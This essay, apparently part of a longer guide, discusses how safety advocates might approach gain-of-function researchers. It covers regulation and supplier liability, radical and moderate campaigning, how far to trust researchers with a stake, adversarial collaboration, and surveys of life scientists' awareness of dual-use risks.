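Some evidence suggests that regulation drives laboratories out of pathogen research. Crawford and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Wurtz and two co-authors for the claim that laboratories have given up valuable work because rules raised their costs and took up staff time. But the critic overstated how much pathogen research differs from finance, since companies also do this research and academics can advance their careers through it.

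#### Making suppliers liable

The outsider then proposed regulating the companies that sell to laboratories. Money launderers are hard to catch, so governments make banks look for them, and can fine a bank that unknowingly helps a launderer if it didn't try hard enough to avoid it. Governments could likewise require companies that sell equipment, chemicals or laboratory animals to investigate their customers, and fine those whose checks were too weak. A government can collect a large fine more easily from a profitable supplier than from a small laboratory with no money.

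The critic replied that gain-of-function research isn't a crime. Banks can try to eliminate money laundering, but a supplier would have to judge whether each experiment was worth its risk. The supplier would gain almost nothing if the research succeeded and could face serious consequences if it went wrong, so it would refuse to sell to anyone in the field.

Invented figures show when this would happen. Suppose an order earns the supplier $2,000, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the customer uses it in an experiment that ends in disaster. If the supplier must then pay a $50 million fine even if it checked the customer, its expected fine is $5,000, and it will refuse the order. If it is fined only when it skipped a $300 check, it can make the check, sell to customers who pass, and keep $1,700. The outsider had proposed something like the second rule, so the critic's objection is weaker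 than it looks. The objection becomes stronger if the law doesn't define an adequate check, because a nervous supplier may then treat every order as though checking wouldn't protect it from the fine.

The outsider admitted that money-laundering rules also harm innocent people. Banks can't be certain who is guilty, so they turn away some immigrants, poor people and customers with few documents, and governments accept this harm. Supplier checks would also disrupt some legitimate research. But there are far fewer biomedical researchers than money transfers, so someone could examine each case more carefully. The outsider claimed only that researchers underestimated how lightly governments regulated them, not that finance was a particularly good model. The critic finally proposed that rules be stricter where people have stronger reasons to do the work. By that standard, pathogen research might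 need only modest extra regulation, although the possible harm surely matters too.

#### Whether a ban would be wrong

All this assumes that driving researchers out would be a failure. Another participant saw no need to motivate scientists to do gain-of-function research, and thought the research had distracted virologists from more useful questions, such as how viruses spread through the air. Someone else said that calls for a ban could be right even if they came mostly from people who knew less about the field. Scientists want to continue their work and may not be experts in risk, so their dislike of a ban doesn't show that a ban is wrong.

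That is correct, and it applies to an advocate who drops a proposal because virologists hate it. But the virologists' reasons still need an answer, especially where they say that a definition covers harmless work.

A ban also needs enforcement. The critic thought only terrorists would do gain-of-function research if it were illegal, but ordinary people break biological rules when they have something to gain. After New Zealand's government refused to approve a rabbit virus for pest control, the virus began to spread there in 1997. According to Crawford and colleagues, the authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it.

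### Choosing between a conversation and a law

Suppose engagement would certainly cut the risk from a field by 20%, but would also prevent a law that would cut it by 50%. If advocates press for the law instead, and its chance of passing is *p*, they cut the risk by 50% × *p* on average. That is better than engagement when *p* is above 40%.

Delay raises the chance of passing that a law needs before pressing for it is better than engagement. If engagement starts working at once and the law takes four years to pass, the law is in force for only six of the first ten years. Over that decade, pressing for it is better only if its chance of passing exceeds two-thirds.

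Engagement could prevent a law if it produces a voluntary safety standard and lawmakers decide that the problem is solved. It could also make a law more likely, because laboratories that already follow the standard may want a law that binds their rivals too. An advocate may therefore not have to choose between engaging and pushing for a law. If engagement cuts the risk by 20% and the law then halves what remains, together they cut it by 60%. The figures in the table are based on a 60% chance that the law passes if nobody engages.

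| Strategy | Chance that the law passes | Average cut in risk (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement that rules out the law | 0% | 20% |
| Pressing for the law alone | 60% | 30% |
| Both, if engagement makes the law less likely | 40% | 36% |
| Both, if engagement doesn't affect the law | 60% | 44% |

With these figures, doing both is better than pressing for the law alone unless engagement lowers the law's chances of passing below 25%. Doing both is still better if the advocate loses some support in the legislature as a result, but not if they lose most of it.

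### Radical and moderate campaigners

Advocates can combine engagement with outside pressure by dividing the work between organisations. One group can campaign for a ban while another talks to the laboratories. Sociologists call the more extreme group a movement's radical flank. It might help the moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

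According to the activist magazine Waging Nonviolence (2022), the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major US civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found evidence that radicals help moderates. But donation records can't easily show what caused what. For example, some radicals may turn to extreme tactics because a moderate group is already attracting all the support.

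Experiments avoid that problem. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group in the same movement. Everyone read the same description of the moderate group, but the first group's aims and tactics were each either radical or moderate. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood.

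In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it didn't. The difference is real but small, about a seventh of the standard deviation in people's answers. Radical aims had little effect on their own. A campaigner who politely asks Congress to ban all gain-of-function research has a radical aim and moderate tactics, so these results give little reason to think that she makes other advocates look better.

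Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have favoured the moderates, because participants read about the two groups close together and could easily compare them. But other experiments also suggest that radicals mostly hurt themselves. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested reactions to environmental protests among 485 participants in the UK and 455 in the US. Radicals raised support for moderates in the UK study, and the radicals themselves lost support in the US study. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which extreme protests could alienate people from the activists but didn't measurably reduce support for the wider movement.

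*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports less encouraging results. In three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself. A moderate advocate might then get a larger share of a smaller group of supporters.

Outside the laboratory the effects are harder to see. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, studied a British group that disrupted traffic and sporting events to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. In their small survey, 83% of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. It had no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or the licences. The government did cite the group's protests to justify new laws against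 protest. Berglund and colleagues think "the jury is still out" on whether the group's unpopularity affected the wider climate movement. (Davis and Finnerty had belonged to other climate groups that used civil disobedience, which they disclosed.)

All these studies are about the public, but the advocate in the bird flu example also has to keep the trust of a laboratory head. If protesters have published his home address, he may not care that she disapproves of them. If she does disapprove, she can still tell him so, and it may help. If he later finds out she was planning the protests with them, he will probably stop talking to her.

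## How far to believe researchers who have a stake

Suppose the head of the bird flu laboratory tells the advocate that his virus will almost certainly never escape. She may suspect that he says this because he could otherwise lose his grant, and she may be right, but the grant has no effect on whether the filters hold the virus in. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to accept or reject a claim purely because of its source. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis mocked a version in which people assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he came to make the mistake.

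His motive matters when she has only his word. If he shows her an outside engineer's test of the filters, she can ring the engineer, so it makes little difference who gave her the report. But if he only tells her that the filters work, she is relying on his judgement and honesty, and the grant is a good reason to trust both a little less.

### What his word is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much less. Imagine 200 projects like his, 100 of them safe and 100 dangerous, so that before he speaks the chance that his is safe is 50%. Suppose he would call 95 of the safe projects safe, but also 80 of the dangerous ones. (He need not be lying about those 80, since he may have convinced himself.) He would then say "safe" 175 times and be right 95 times, so his reassurance raises the chance only to 54%:

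P(safe | he says safe) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54

The researcher would call only 25 of the 200 projects dangerous, and 20 of those really would be. So if he admits that a project is dangerous, there is an 80% chance that he is right. The table compares him with an outside reviewer who gains nothing either way.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the work is safe | Chance of hearing it if the work is dangerous | Chance afterwards that the work is safe (invented figures) |
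|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory head says "safe" | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Laboratory head says "dangerous" | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Reviewer says "safe" | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Reviewer says "dangerous" | 10% | 80% | 11% |

Nine independent reassurances from people like him would carry as much weight as one from the reviewer. But his colleagues probably aren't independent, because they trained in the same laboratories and face the same pressures, so an open letter signed by 100 virologists may be only slightly stronger evidence than one signed by ten.

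An advocate might think there is a 50% chance that a researcher's work is safe. If he would call it safe 95% of the time whether it was or not, his reassurance should leave her estimate at 50%. She could then ignore the reassurance, but it would be a sign of danger only if he were more likely to call the work safe when it was dangerous than when it was safe.

All this depends on figures that the advocate has to guess. She can estimate them roughly by asking the researcher which experiments in his field nobody should do. If he names several, and has turned one down himself, his approval of the one under discussion means more. She should also ask whether he gains anything by admitting a danger, since a laboratory head who says his building is dangerous may want a new one.

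### Sponsored drug trials

Nobody seems to have counted how often virologists call dangerous work safe. The evidence is much better in medicine, where companies often pay for trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The ratio for harms was 1.37, but it came from only four papers and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so we can conclude almost nothing from it.

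The usual checks on a study's methods didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A careful reader may therefore find nothing wrong with a sponsored study's methods, and would do better to check whether its results support its conclusions.

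These comparisons can't show that sponsorship caused the whole difference, because companies might pay for trials of better drugs or test them against weak competitors. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that they do both. To account for this, she compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded alone, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across her whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved.

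Most of this effect arose after the trials ended, because those with results that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other research practices were changing too. A laboratory head could similarly mislead the advocate without saying anything false, by telling her only about the inspections that went well. She should ask for every incident report from the past five years, not just the ones he considers relevant.

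Researchers' personal financial ties may matter as well as who funds their work. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* describes a study in *The BMJ* in which more than half of the lead investigators in drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Trials led by people with such ties were more likely to have positive results, even after the researchers accounted for who funded the work. The ties might have influenced the investigators, or companies might hire people who already believe in their drugs.

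None of these figures applies directly to virology. The distortion may be smaller there, because a drug company sells what it tests and a virologist usually doesn't. It may also be larger, because a drug trial has a comparison group and agreed measures of success, while a laboratory head's opinion of the safety of his own laboratory has neither.

People also judge in their own favour when they have no career at stake. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments in which volunteers took the two sides of a lawsuit. In one, volunteers were randomly assigned to represent either a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 or the driver he was suing, and both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case. Their predictions of what a judge had awarded tended to favour their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein attributed this bias to selective evaluation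 of the information, and found that it made the two sides less likely to settle. The bias appeared within a single session, so it may be stronger in the laboratory head, who has held his views for most of his working life.

### What practitioners know best

A stake is most likely to distort broad judgements about whether research is worth its risk. In *Dual-use decision making*, the bioethicist Nicholas Evans (2015) notes that people give too much weight to benefits that are close and meaningful to them, such as a scientist's enjoyment of research, and too little to effects on strangers in the future. Virologists also lack some of the relevant expertise, and may know no more about vaccine manufacturing than advocates do. The benefit of an experiment that could lead to a vaccine depends on whether companies can make enough doses and whether those doses reach the countries where a pandemic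 is most likely to start. Evans points out that a failure at any of these stages could cancel the benefit.

Practitioners are much more useful on how the work is done and which rules would fail. *Gain-of-function experiments* (Duprex, Fouchier, Imperiale and colleagues, *Nature Reviews Microbiology*, published online December 2014) is one good source for this. It collects five scientists' answers to the same questions, given during the dispute over making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Paul Duprex and Ron Fouchier defended the research, and Fouchier had done some of the most disputed experiments. Marc Lipsitch and David Relman opposed creating new viruses that could cause a pandemic. Michael Imperiale was somewhere in between.

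One question was whether journals should remove dangerous details from papers. Duprex called removal a blunt instrument. By the time a paper reaches an editor, researchers may have already presented the results in laboratory meetings, seminars and conference posters, and he couldn't imagine how anyone would regulate those. He thought oversight was most likely to work when researchers needed money and facilities for an experiment. Fouchier warned that scientists who lose one funder can look for another.

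Both men had an interest in publishing everything. Still, the advocate can check what Duprex says about conferences by going to one. His remark about the funding stage is more believable because he was directing regulators to the point where they could most easily stop work like his own. Relman, whose stake was the opposite, also thought that discussion was far more effective before an experiment than after it, so neither man's stake is likely to explain their agreement.

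Fouchier's account of his own precautions contains claims that deserve different amounts of belief. He wrote that his staff had vaccinations against H5N1, could take antiviral drugs and could go into quarantine in special wards. An inspector could confirm all of that quite easily. But he also wrote that there was no evidence that current containment was insufficient, since more than a century of research on dangerous pathogens had caused no major outbreak. (Some people blame a laboratory for the 1977 influenza epidemic, but Fouchier said that nobody knew what had happened.)

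The advocate doesn't need to be a virologist to question that inference. If the chance of such an outbreak were 1% a year, a century would still pass without one about 37% of the time, and experiments like Fouchier's were only a few years old. Lipsitch instead used incident reports, in which US laboratories recorded a possible release or loss of an especially dangerous pathogen more than twice a week, and at least two accidental infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years of work at the second-highest containment level. Fouchier objected that people were wrongly treating every incident as one that could lead to spread outside the laboratory. He may well be right, but whether he is depends on the reports, not on his skill at running a laboratory.

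Formal declarations of interest help only a little. Fouchier declared US and European funding for gain-of-function research, and Lipsitch declared funding from Pfizer and another organisation for vaccine modelling. Duprex declared no competing interests but wrote, "Selfishly, I believe my discipline deserves better."

### Advocates have stakes too

An advocate who has spent ten years warning about bird flu experiments has donors to keep and would be embarrassed if the danger turned out to be small. Suppose she calls work dangerous 95% of the time when it is dangerous and 80% of the time when it is safe. Her warning then raises a 50% chance of danger to only 54%, so it is exactly as informative as the laboratory head's reassurance. If she called only half of the safe projects dangerous, her warning would raise the chance to 66%. She can make herself more believable by saying publicly which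 experiments she doesn't mind.

Lipsitch did something like this when he wrote that the funding pause affected only about 18 projects, that he didn't want to curtail research on dangerous pathogens in general, and that some of the paused work might properly resume. Relman said that people had slightly exaggerated both the pros and the cons, a small concession against his own side.

Either the advocate or the laboratory head may be nearly right, or both may be wrong about something neither has thought to question, so the truth does not necessarily lie halfway between them. Evans's warning about leaving these decisions to scientists also applies to "anyone other single group", including people who campaign for safety.

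### Adversarial collaboration

Opponents who don't trust each other's evidence can try to produce some together. In an adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered, they identify exactly what they disagree about and agree on what evidence would resolve it. They then gather that evidence jointly and publish it, whoever turns out to be right. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* says that Kahneman was frustrated with scholars who talked past each other and cited only the findings that suited them.

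*Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* gives an example from another heated subject. Its "proponents" thought that students who support cancellation mostly want to discriminate against conservative views. Its "critics" expected students to care more about professional standards and harm to vulnerable groups. The two sides registered four hypotheses in advance and brought in an impartial referee. The proponents also committed to calling support for restrictions a problem if it exceeded 20%. Before either sees the accident records, a laboratory head and an advocate could likewise agree on how many accidents a year would be too many.

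People who finish adversarial collaborations mostly like them. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, but 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

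This is probably too optimistic, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied. But the replies also show how stubborn people are even after they have agreed to the test, and these were mostly academics arguing about psychology, with no laboratory to lose. The participants recommended choosing a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, signing a written agreement at the start and including some junior researchers, who are less attached to the old theories. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

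Adversarial collaboration has other limits. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* points out that one side can't start one alone, and that a decade-old debate will need years of funding. Opponents may also compromise on a test that neither cares much about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a project comparing theories of consciousness, warns that researchers looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can end up testing peripheral points.

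### What the five scientists agreed on

The five scientists in the 2014 article answered separately, wrote no joint conclusion and tested nothing, so it was not a full adversarial collaboration. Even so, their answers overlap more than one would expect from the public argument. Both camps wanted research on dangerous pathogens to continue in some form and accepted that laboratories have accidents. Duprex, Fouchier and Imperiale complained that there had been little real debate, and Lipsitch thought such a debate was long overdue. Duprex said people with opposing views rarely met, and Imperiale wanted them to sit down in a room together. Duprex, who opposed limits on particular types of experiment, also said scientists shouldn't completely resist calculating risks and benefits.

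They disagreed about whether anyone should do the experiments and whether the government had been right to pause funding for them.

| Scientist | Whether the experiments are needed | The 2014 funding pause |
|---|---|---|
| Duprex | Yes, virologists would lose a powerful tool without them | Opposed it |
| Fouchier | Yes, other methods can never replace them | Hoped it would end with the work continuing |
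| Imperiale | They can be useful, and some may have alternatives | Disliked its vague wording and lack of an end date |
| Lipsitch | Nobody had made a quantitative case for the ones that create pandemic risk | Called it long overdue |
| Relman | Generally not, if they create new agents that could cause widespread harm | Strongly supported it |

The two sides could test some of this together. Fouchier listed the meaning of laboratory incident reports among the easier questions that people should answer first. He and Lipsitch could have agreed on what makes an incident capable of starting an outbreak, each predicted how many reports would qualify, and had a referee sort a random sample of reports without knowing which laboratories they came from. They could also have chosen some published gain-of-function results and asked other virologists how many a safer method would have found. Relman thought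 some alternatives might be only slightly less informative, whereas Fouchier thought many traits showed up only in the natural form of a pathogen.

Even good answers wouldn't settle how much risk to the public a given piece of knowledge is worth. Fouchier thought that no one could truly quantify the risks or the benefits, so weighing them would remain a judgement call. Lipsitch wanted numbers because they would take attention away from whose laboratory was safe and whose science was important. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* suggests that people whose values conflict should test the factual assumptions behind their disagreement. In this dispute, they could check whether past experiments had changed a vaccine or a surveillance programme.

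The COVID-19 pandemic didn't settle the argument either. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, another microbiologist, concluded that the pandemic had validated some arguments of both camps and cast doubt on others.

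## What surveys and interviews say about practitioners

The five scientists who answered questions about gain-of-function research in 2014 had all followed the dispute closely. Most life scientists haven't, so an advocate who writes to one may be the first person to raise the subject. Surveys and interviews give a rough idea of how common ignorance, bad incentives and sincere disagreement are, at least among people willing to answer.

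### The 2007 survey of American life scientists

In August 2007 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences. After six reminders, 1,570 people (about 16%) had completed it and another 384 had answered part of it. Most respondents were academics in mid-career or later. The questions covered their own research, the chance of bioterrorism, and who should oversee dual-use work.

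According to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey* (2009), 15% of the life scientists who answered the question (260 of 1,744) had changed something about their work because they worried that somebody might use it for bioterrorism. Most of the committee running the survey hadn't expected so many. When 59 people at a biosecurity forum in Budapest guessed how many US life scientists had taken such steps, 43 said fewer than ten.

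The most common change, made by 9%, was to talk less about the research. About 4% had decided against a particular project or experiment, 4% against working with particular people, and 1% had withheld a manuscript. Nobody checked these reports, and some of the changes may not have made anyone safer. For example, a scientist might have counted turning away a foreign student as a precaution. A few respondents wrote comments hostile to foreign scientists, which disturbed the committee.

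The respondents liked safeguards much better when scientists would run them.

| Proposal | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Lead scientists should make the first assessment of their own work | Almost 90% |
| Professional societies should have codes of conduct for dual-use research | 82% |
| Funders should make applicants attest that they have considered dual-use risks | Almost 60% |
| Journals should have policies on publishing dual-use research | 57% |
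| Institutions should review dual-use grant proposals before submission | 40% |
| Scientists should take an oath like the one doctors take | Just under 40% |
| Dual-use research needs more federal oversight | 26% |

Another 46% opposed more federal oversight, and 27% were neutral. Support for codes of conduct doesn't seem to have been very strong, because 66% of respondents didn't know whether any society they belonged to had one that covered dual-use research. Those who thought they knew were often wrong. The society they named second most often was the AAAS itself, which had no code of conduct for its members.

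Journal editors knew little more. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

### Who answered

The committee said its survey should be seen as "generating hypotheses rather than providing conclusive results". The AAAS had email addresses for only about a third of its life science members, according to *Approach*, the National Academies' chapter on methods. It also separated names from answers to protect members' anonymity, so nobody could compare the people who replied with those who didn't.

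One result suggests that the respondents were unusual. A quarter said they had worked with "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that US law controls most strictly, but the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of US life scientists could legally have been doing so at the time. Some had probably worked with them before registration became compulsory, and others may have misunderstood the question. But scientists who had dealt with the rules may also have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about them.

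We therefore can't tell from the survey what share of American life scientists had changed their work. If nobody who ignored the emails had changed anything, the share among the scientists contacted would be under 3%, not 15%.

Low response rates are an even bigger problem for an advocate who wants to learn about careless laboratories. Suppose a field has 800 careful scientists and 200 careless ones, and 20% of the careful ones answer a survey but only 5% of the careless ones do. The advocate will get 160 replies from careful scientists and ten from careless ones, so the careless will make up 6% of her sample even though they are 20% of the field. Some of those ten may also describe themselves as careful.

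### Awareness in different fields

Studies in other countries have mostly found that scientists know little about dual-use risks. In the mid-2000s Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert ran seminars to discuss the subject with life scientists in the UK and elsewhere. Few participants had given biosecurity much thought or knew about the debate over dual-use research, and few saw bioweapons as a substantial threat. Participants in twelve US seminars in 2006 were more aware, but the organisers had arranged those seminars through personal contacts, who may have been better informed than their colleagues.

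*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research in eight countries, including Argentina, Kenya and Ukraine, that found practising life scientists had little awareness of dual-use threats or of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Millett, Dando and Shang (2024) still described awareness as low in *Biological security education needs constant and systematic promotion*.

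But researchers who work with dangerous pathogens are probably better informed than other researchers. In a Swiss project, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, scientists who studied influenza and other harmful agents said they already considered biosecurity when designing experiments and often discussed it in the laboratory. Participants from most other fields thought awareness was low among their colleagues and students, and even among biosafety officers. Similarly, in the American survey, 38% of respondents who considered their own research dual-use had changed something about it, compared with 11% of those who didn't.

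The researchers advocates worry about most therefore seem the least likely to be acting out of ignorance of the risks. The head of the bird flu laboratory has almost certainly heard that his work is dangerous. If an advocate begins by telling him so, she may only convince him that she hasn't read much about his field.

A safety advocate may have more to teach researchers who don't work with pathogens. *The Dual-Use Education Gap* (Vinke, Rais and Millett, 2022) studied what life science students know about dual-use research of this kind. Export controls and similar measures mostly try to keep people from obtaining pathogens, so scientists doing other research have to notice dangers themselves. The drug discovery researchers at first failed to do this.

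### A survey that used scientists' own standards

In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) compared what scientists do with what they think their colleagues should do. (Relman is the microbiologist who in 2014 opposed the creation of new pandemic agents, so he has a side in the wider dispute.) In early 2022 they emailed 347 researchers in departments that do life science research at a prestigious US university, offering $20 gift cards for taking part, and 53% responded. After removing people who had rushed or failed an attention check, they analysed 127 responses, of which only 27 came from faculty.

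Most participants answered questions about one of three risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of material from the laboratory, or the release of information that others could misuse. They said how often they considered that risk in their own laboratory, and how often a typical scientist in their research community should consider it. Only 17 of 84 people considered the risk at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should. For deliberate misuse, the figure was two of 31. Faculty did better on this measure than students, postdocs and staff, but there were only six or seven faculty members in each group.

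Some of this probably comes from lack of training. About 70% of participants had attended a course on laboratory accidents, but only 13% had attended one on deliberate misuse, and only 7% had attended one on releasing dangerous information. Between 71% and 93%, depending on the risk, said they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it. But most thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from spending time on risk, and only seven people thought the opposite.

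It's easy to set a high standard in a questionnaire, so these answers may exaggerate how much the participants care. They may also exaggerate how far the participants fall short, because none of them worked at the highest containment level, only four worked at the one below it, and most thought their laboratory could do little or no harm. Someone in that position might reasonably worry less often than she thinks a typical colleague should. Greene and colleagues suspect that the people who didn't reply were less interested in risk than those who did, which seems likely. But a survey of mostly low-risk laboratories can't show how people behave in dangerous ones.

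Participants rated the burden of dealing with information risks at 2.4 out of 5 when designing a study and 3.3 when writing it up, which is useful to an advocate choosing when to approach a researcher. Duprex and Relman had also favoured intervening before an experiment began.

### Ability and motivation

Most of these scientists accept responsibility, but few have had training on misuse. Greene, Palmer and Relman had already argued in *Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management* that courses deal with only part of the problem. They distinguish ability, the knowledge and skill a person needs to take a precaution, from motivation, everything in the person's mind that leads them to try.

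The first example is a scientist working alone in a laboratory at the weekend. She knows how to use her protective equipment, but almost certainly no one will see whether she wears it. If she doesn't bother, another lesson on how to put it on won't help. In another example, a team testing an antiviral therapy realises that others could use its technique to make existing pathogens more virulent. No rule requires the team to stop. Its members need to be able to spot the problem, but also motivated enough to pause the work and ask NIH for advice.

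Besides career incentives, a scientist's motivation includes how burdensome he thinks a precaution will be, whether he expects it to work, and what his colleagues would think of him if he skipped it. A laboratory head may therefore be careful because he wants his staff to respect him, even though caution slows his career. Advocates who look only at career incentives would miss this.

Greene and colleagues' review found plenty of evidence that motivation is often weak. In annual surveys of scientists and safety staff at a US conference, almost half of each group named "competing priorities" as a barrier to better laboratory safety, and apathy came second. In other surveys, 15% to 30% of laboratory scientists thought safety rules reduced their productivity or interfered with discovery. Across three studies, 25% to 38% of laboratory researchers said they had been in an accident they didn't report.

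That last figure is more credible than most self-reports, because people have little reason to admit to an accident that never happened. It may well be too low, since the review cites evidence that people deliberately slant their answers to workplace safety surveys to look better.

Scientists may also care about a risk but keep quiet out of fear. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The “What if?” of Dual-Use Research Awareness*, Michael Stebbins, then the federation's director of biology policy, supported compulsory training but pointed out that it would make every working biologist a potential whistleblower. At the time, biologists had no reliable independent place to take their concerns, and many feared reprisals. He proposed an online advice service, run outside government, that would keep their names from the experts who answered them. An advocate might help these scientists most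 by finding them someone safe to talk to.

### Reasons for opposing regulation

Many scientists have heard the case for regulating dual-use research and reject it. Greene and colleagues' review lists ten of their arguments, drawn from Dando and Rappert's work and two other studies. Some scientists think the risk of misuse is small, or that turning published research into a weapon is too difficult. Others think nobody can stop the research or a determined attacker. Scientists also say they need the research to develop countermeasures, that nobody agrees on what is dangerous, and that oversight would slow down the whole field.

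An advocate shouldn't put all this down to ignorance or self-interest. Virologists may be wrong on some of these points, but biosecurity experts disagree about them too. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen such experts for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. One said that a small, determined group could now make and deliver some biological weapons relatively easily, while another said that people constantly underestimate how hard this is.

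Scientists strongly prefer to manage dual-use risks themselves, but Greene and colleagues observe that almost all of the scientists' arguments against outside regulation apply equally to self-regulation. For example, if nobody can prevent misuse, a laboratory wastes its time by reviewing its own work. Scientists who make that argument and then offer to regulate themselves may want to be left alone, or they may think that some review is inevitable and that their own would do less damage.

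People also tend to play down a problem if they dislike the only solution they can think of, which psychologists call solution aversion. Some scientists may assume that "managing" a risk means stopping the research. An advocate can check whether this is happening by asking a laboratory head about a milder measure, such as redesigning one step of the experiment. If he takes the danger more seriously once he knows she isn't asking him to stop, he had probably dismissed it because of the prospect of a ban.

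### How researchers react to critics

Franz and Alexanian asked experts about common misconceptions and mistakes in biosecurity, and published 14 anonymous answers. The experts were policymakers, grantmakers and researchers who were at least mid-career and whom the interviewers considered trustworthy and established. They were not a representative sample of the field, and were even less representative of the researchers whom advocates want to constrain.

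Expert 7 had heard people complain that pathogen researchers wouldn't engage with them, but the same people spoke to and about the researchers in extremely negative terms. The expert wasn't surprised that people who were "being insulted" didn't want to help. The expert said that researchers who were treated as collaborators were "incredibly enthusiastic to get involved and adapt their practices". If they did refuse, it was because they saw that caution would cause real harm that the biosecurity community hadn't recognised or given enough weight.

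This is encouraging for supporters of engagement, but it is one person's experience, perhaps mostly with willing partners, and Expert 7 didn't say what the researchers changed or whether the changes lasted. The expert also explained refusals entirely by disagreement about harm, and didn't mention careers or grants. A researcher protecting his grant would probably talk about the harm from caution too, so the expert might not have been able to tell self-interest from sincere disagreement.

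Other experts also wanted biosecurity specialists to listen more. Expert 12 thought the specialists failed to get out and talk to people, and Expert 13 wanted them to learn why established scientists and institutions did things differently, even if they still disagreed. Expert 4 said that people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on catastrophic risks, hadn't seriously weighed the benefits of gain-of-function research and tended to start from their conclusion.

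Three experts took a harder line. Expert 1 thought that people in synthetic biology and public health relied too much on historical precedent to imagine new threats, and warned against deferring to authorities whenever they sound confident. Expert 6 criticised optimists who oppose any robust action on dual-use risk because it might limit innovation, and argued that if new tools can do so much good, they can probably do great harm too. Expert 11 defended laws and rules, which can deter bad actors even if some people get around them.

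The three disagreed with Expert 7 mainly about how far to trust practitioners' judgement and how much to rely on rules. None of them recommended insulting anybody, and an advocate could follow their advice and still be polite.

The US government employee who advised newcomers to be diplomatic also described how researchers feel about harsher treatment. Besides the death threats and the institution that avoided writing things down, the employee reported that some people were afraid to say anything in public. Others said that people who wrote critical articles knew nothing about how science or oversight works, or were trying to make a name for themselves. The employee was paraphrasing unnamed virologists, other scientists and biosafety staff, and did not indicate how many felt this way. The employee worked with such people and thought that a complete ban on their research would do more harm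 than good, so may have been inclined to sympathise with them.

The employee had also learned how easily people can stop listening to a critic. After criticising US dual-use "regulations" in front of someone who had helped to write them, the employee was told to reread them, because they were policies, not regulations. The mistake could have ended a valuable working relationship.

If the account of frightened researchers is even partly right, advocates should also read the surveys differently. An institution that won't discuss its work in writing is unlikely to let its staff fill in a questionnaire about accidents, so some of the people who never reply may be careful scientists who fear what a stranger would do with their answers.

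## Whether training and safety standards change conduct

Only 13% of the scientists whom Greene and colleagues surveyed had taken a course on deliberate misuse, so teaching seems an obvious place for advocates to start. Fabio Urbina of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals wanted more of it in his own field. In 2022, after the company's drug-design software had generated thousands of toxic molecules, he told The Verge that people who start working in chemistry "do get informed about misuse of chemistry", but that in machine learning "there's nothing of the sort".

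### What chemistry and computing students learn

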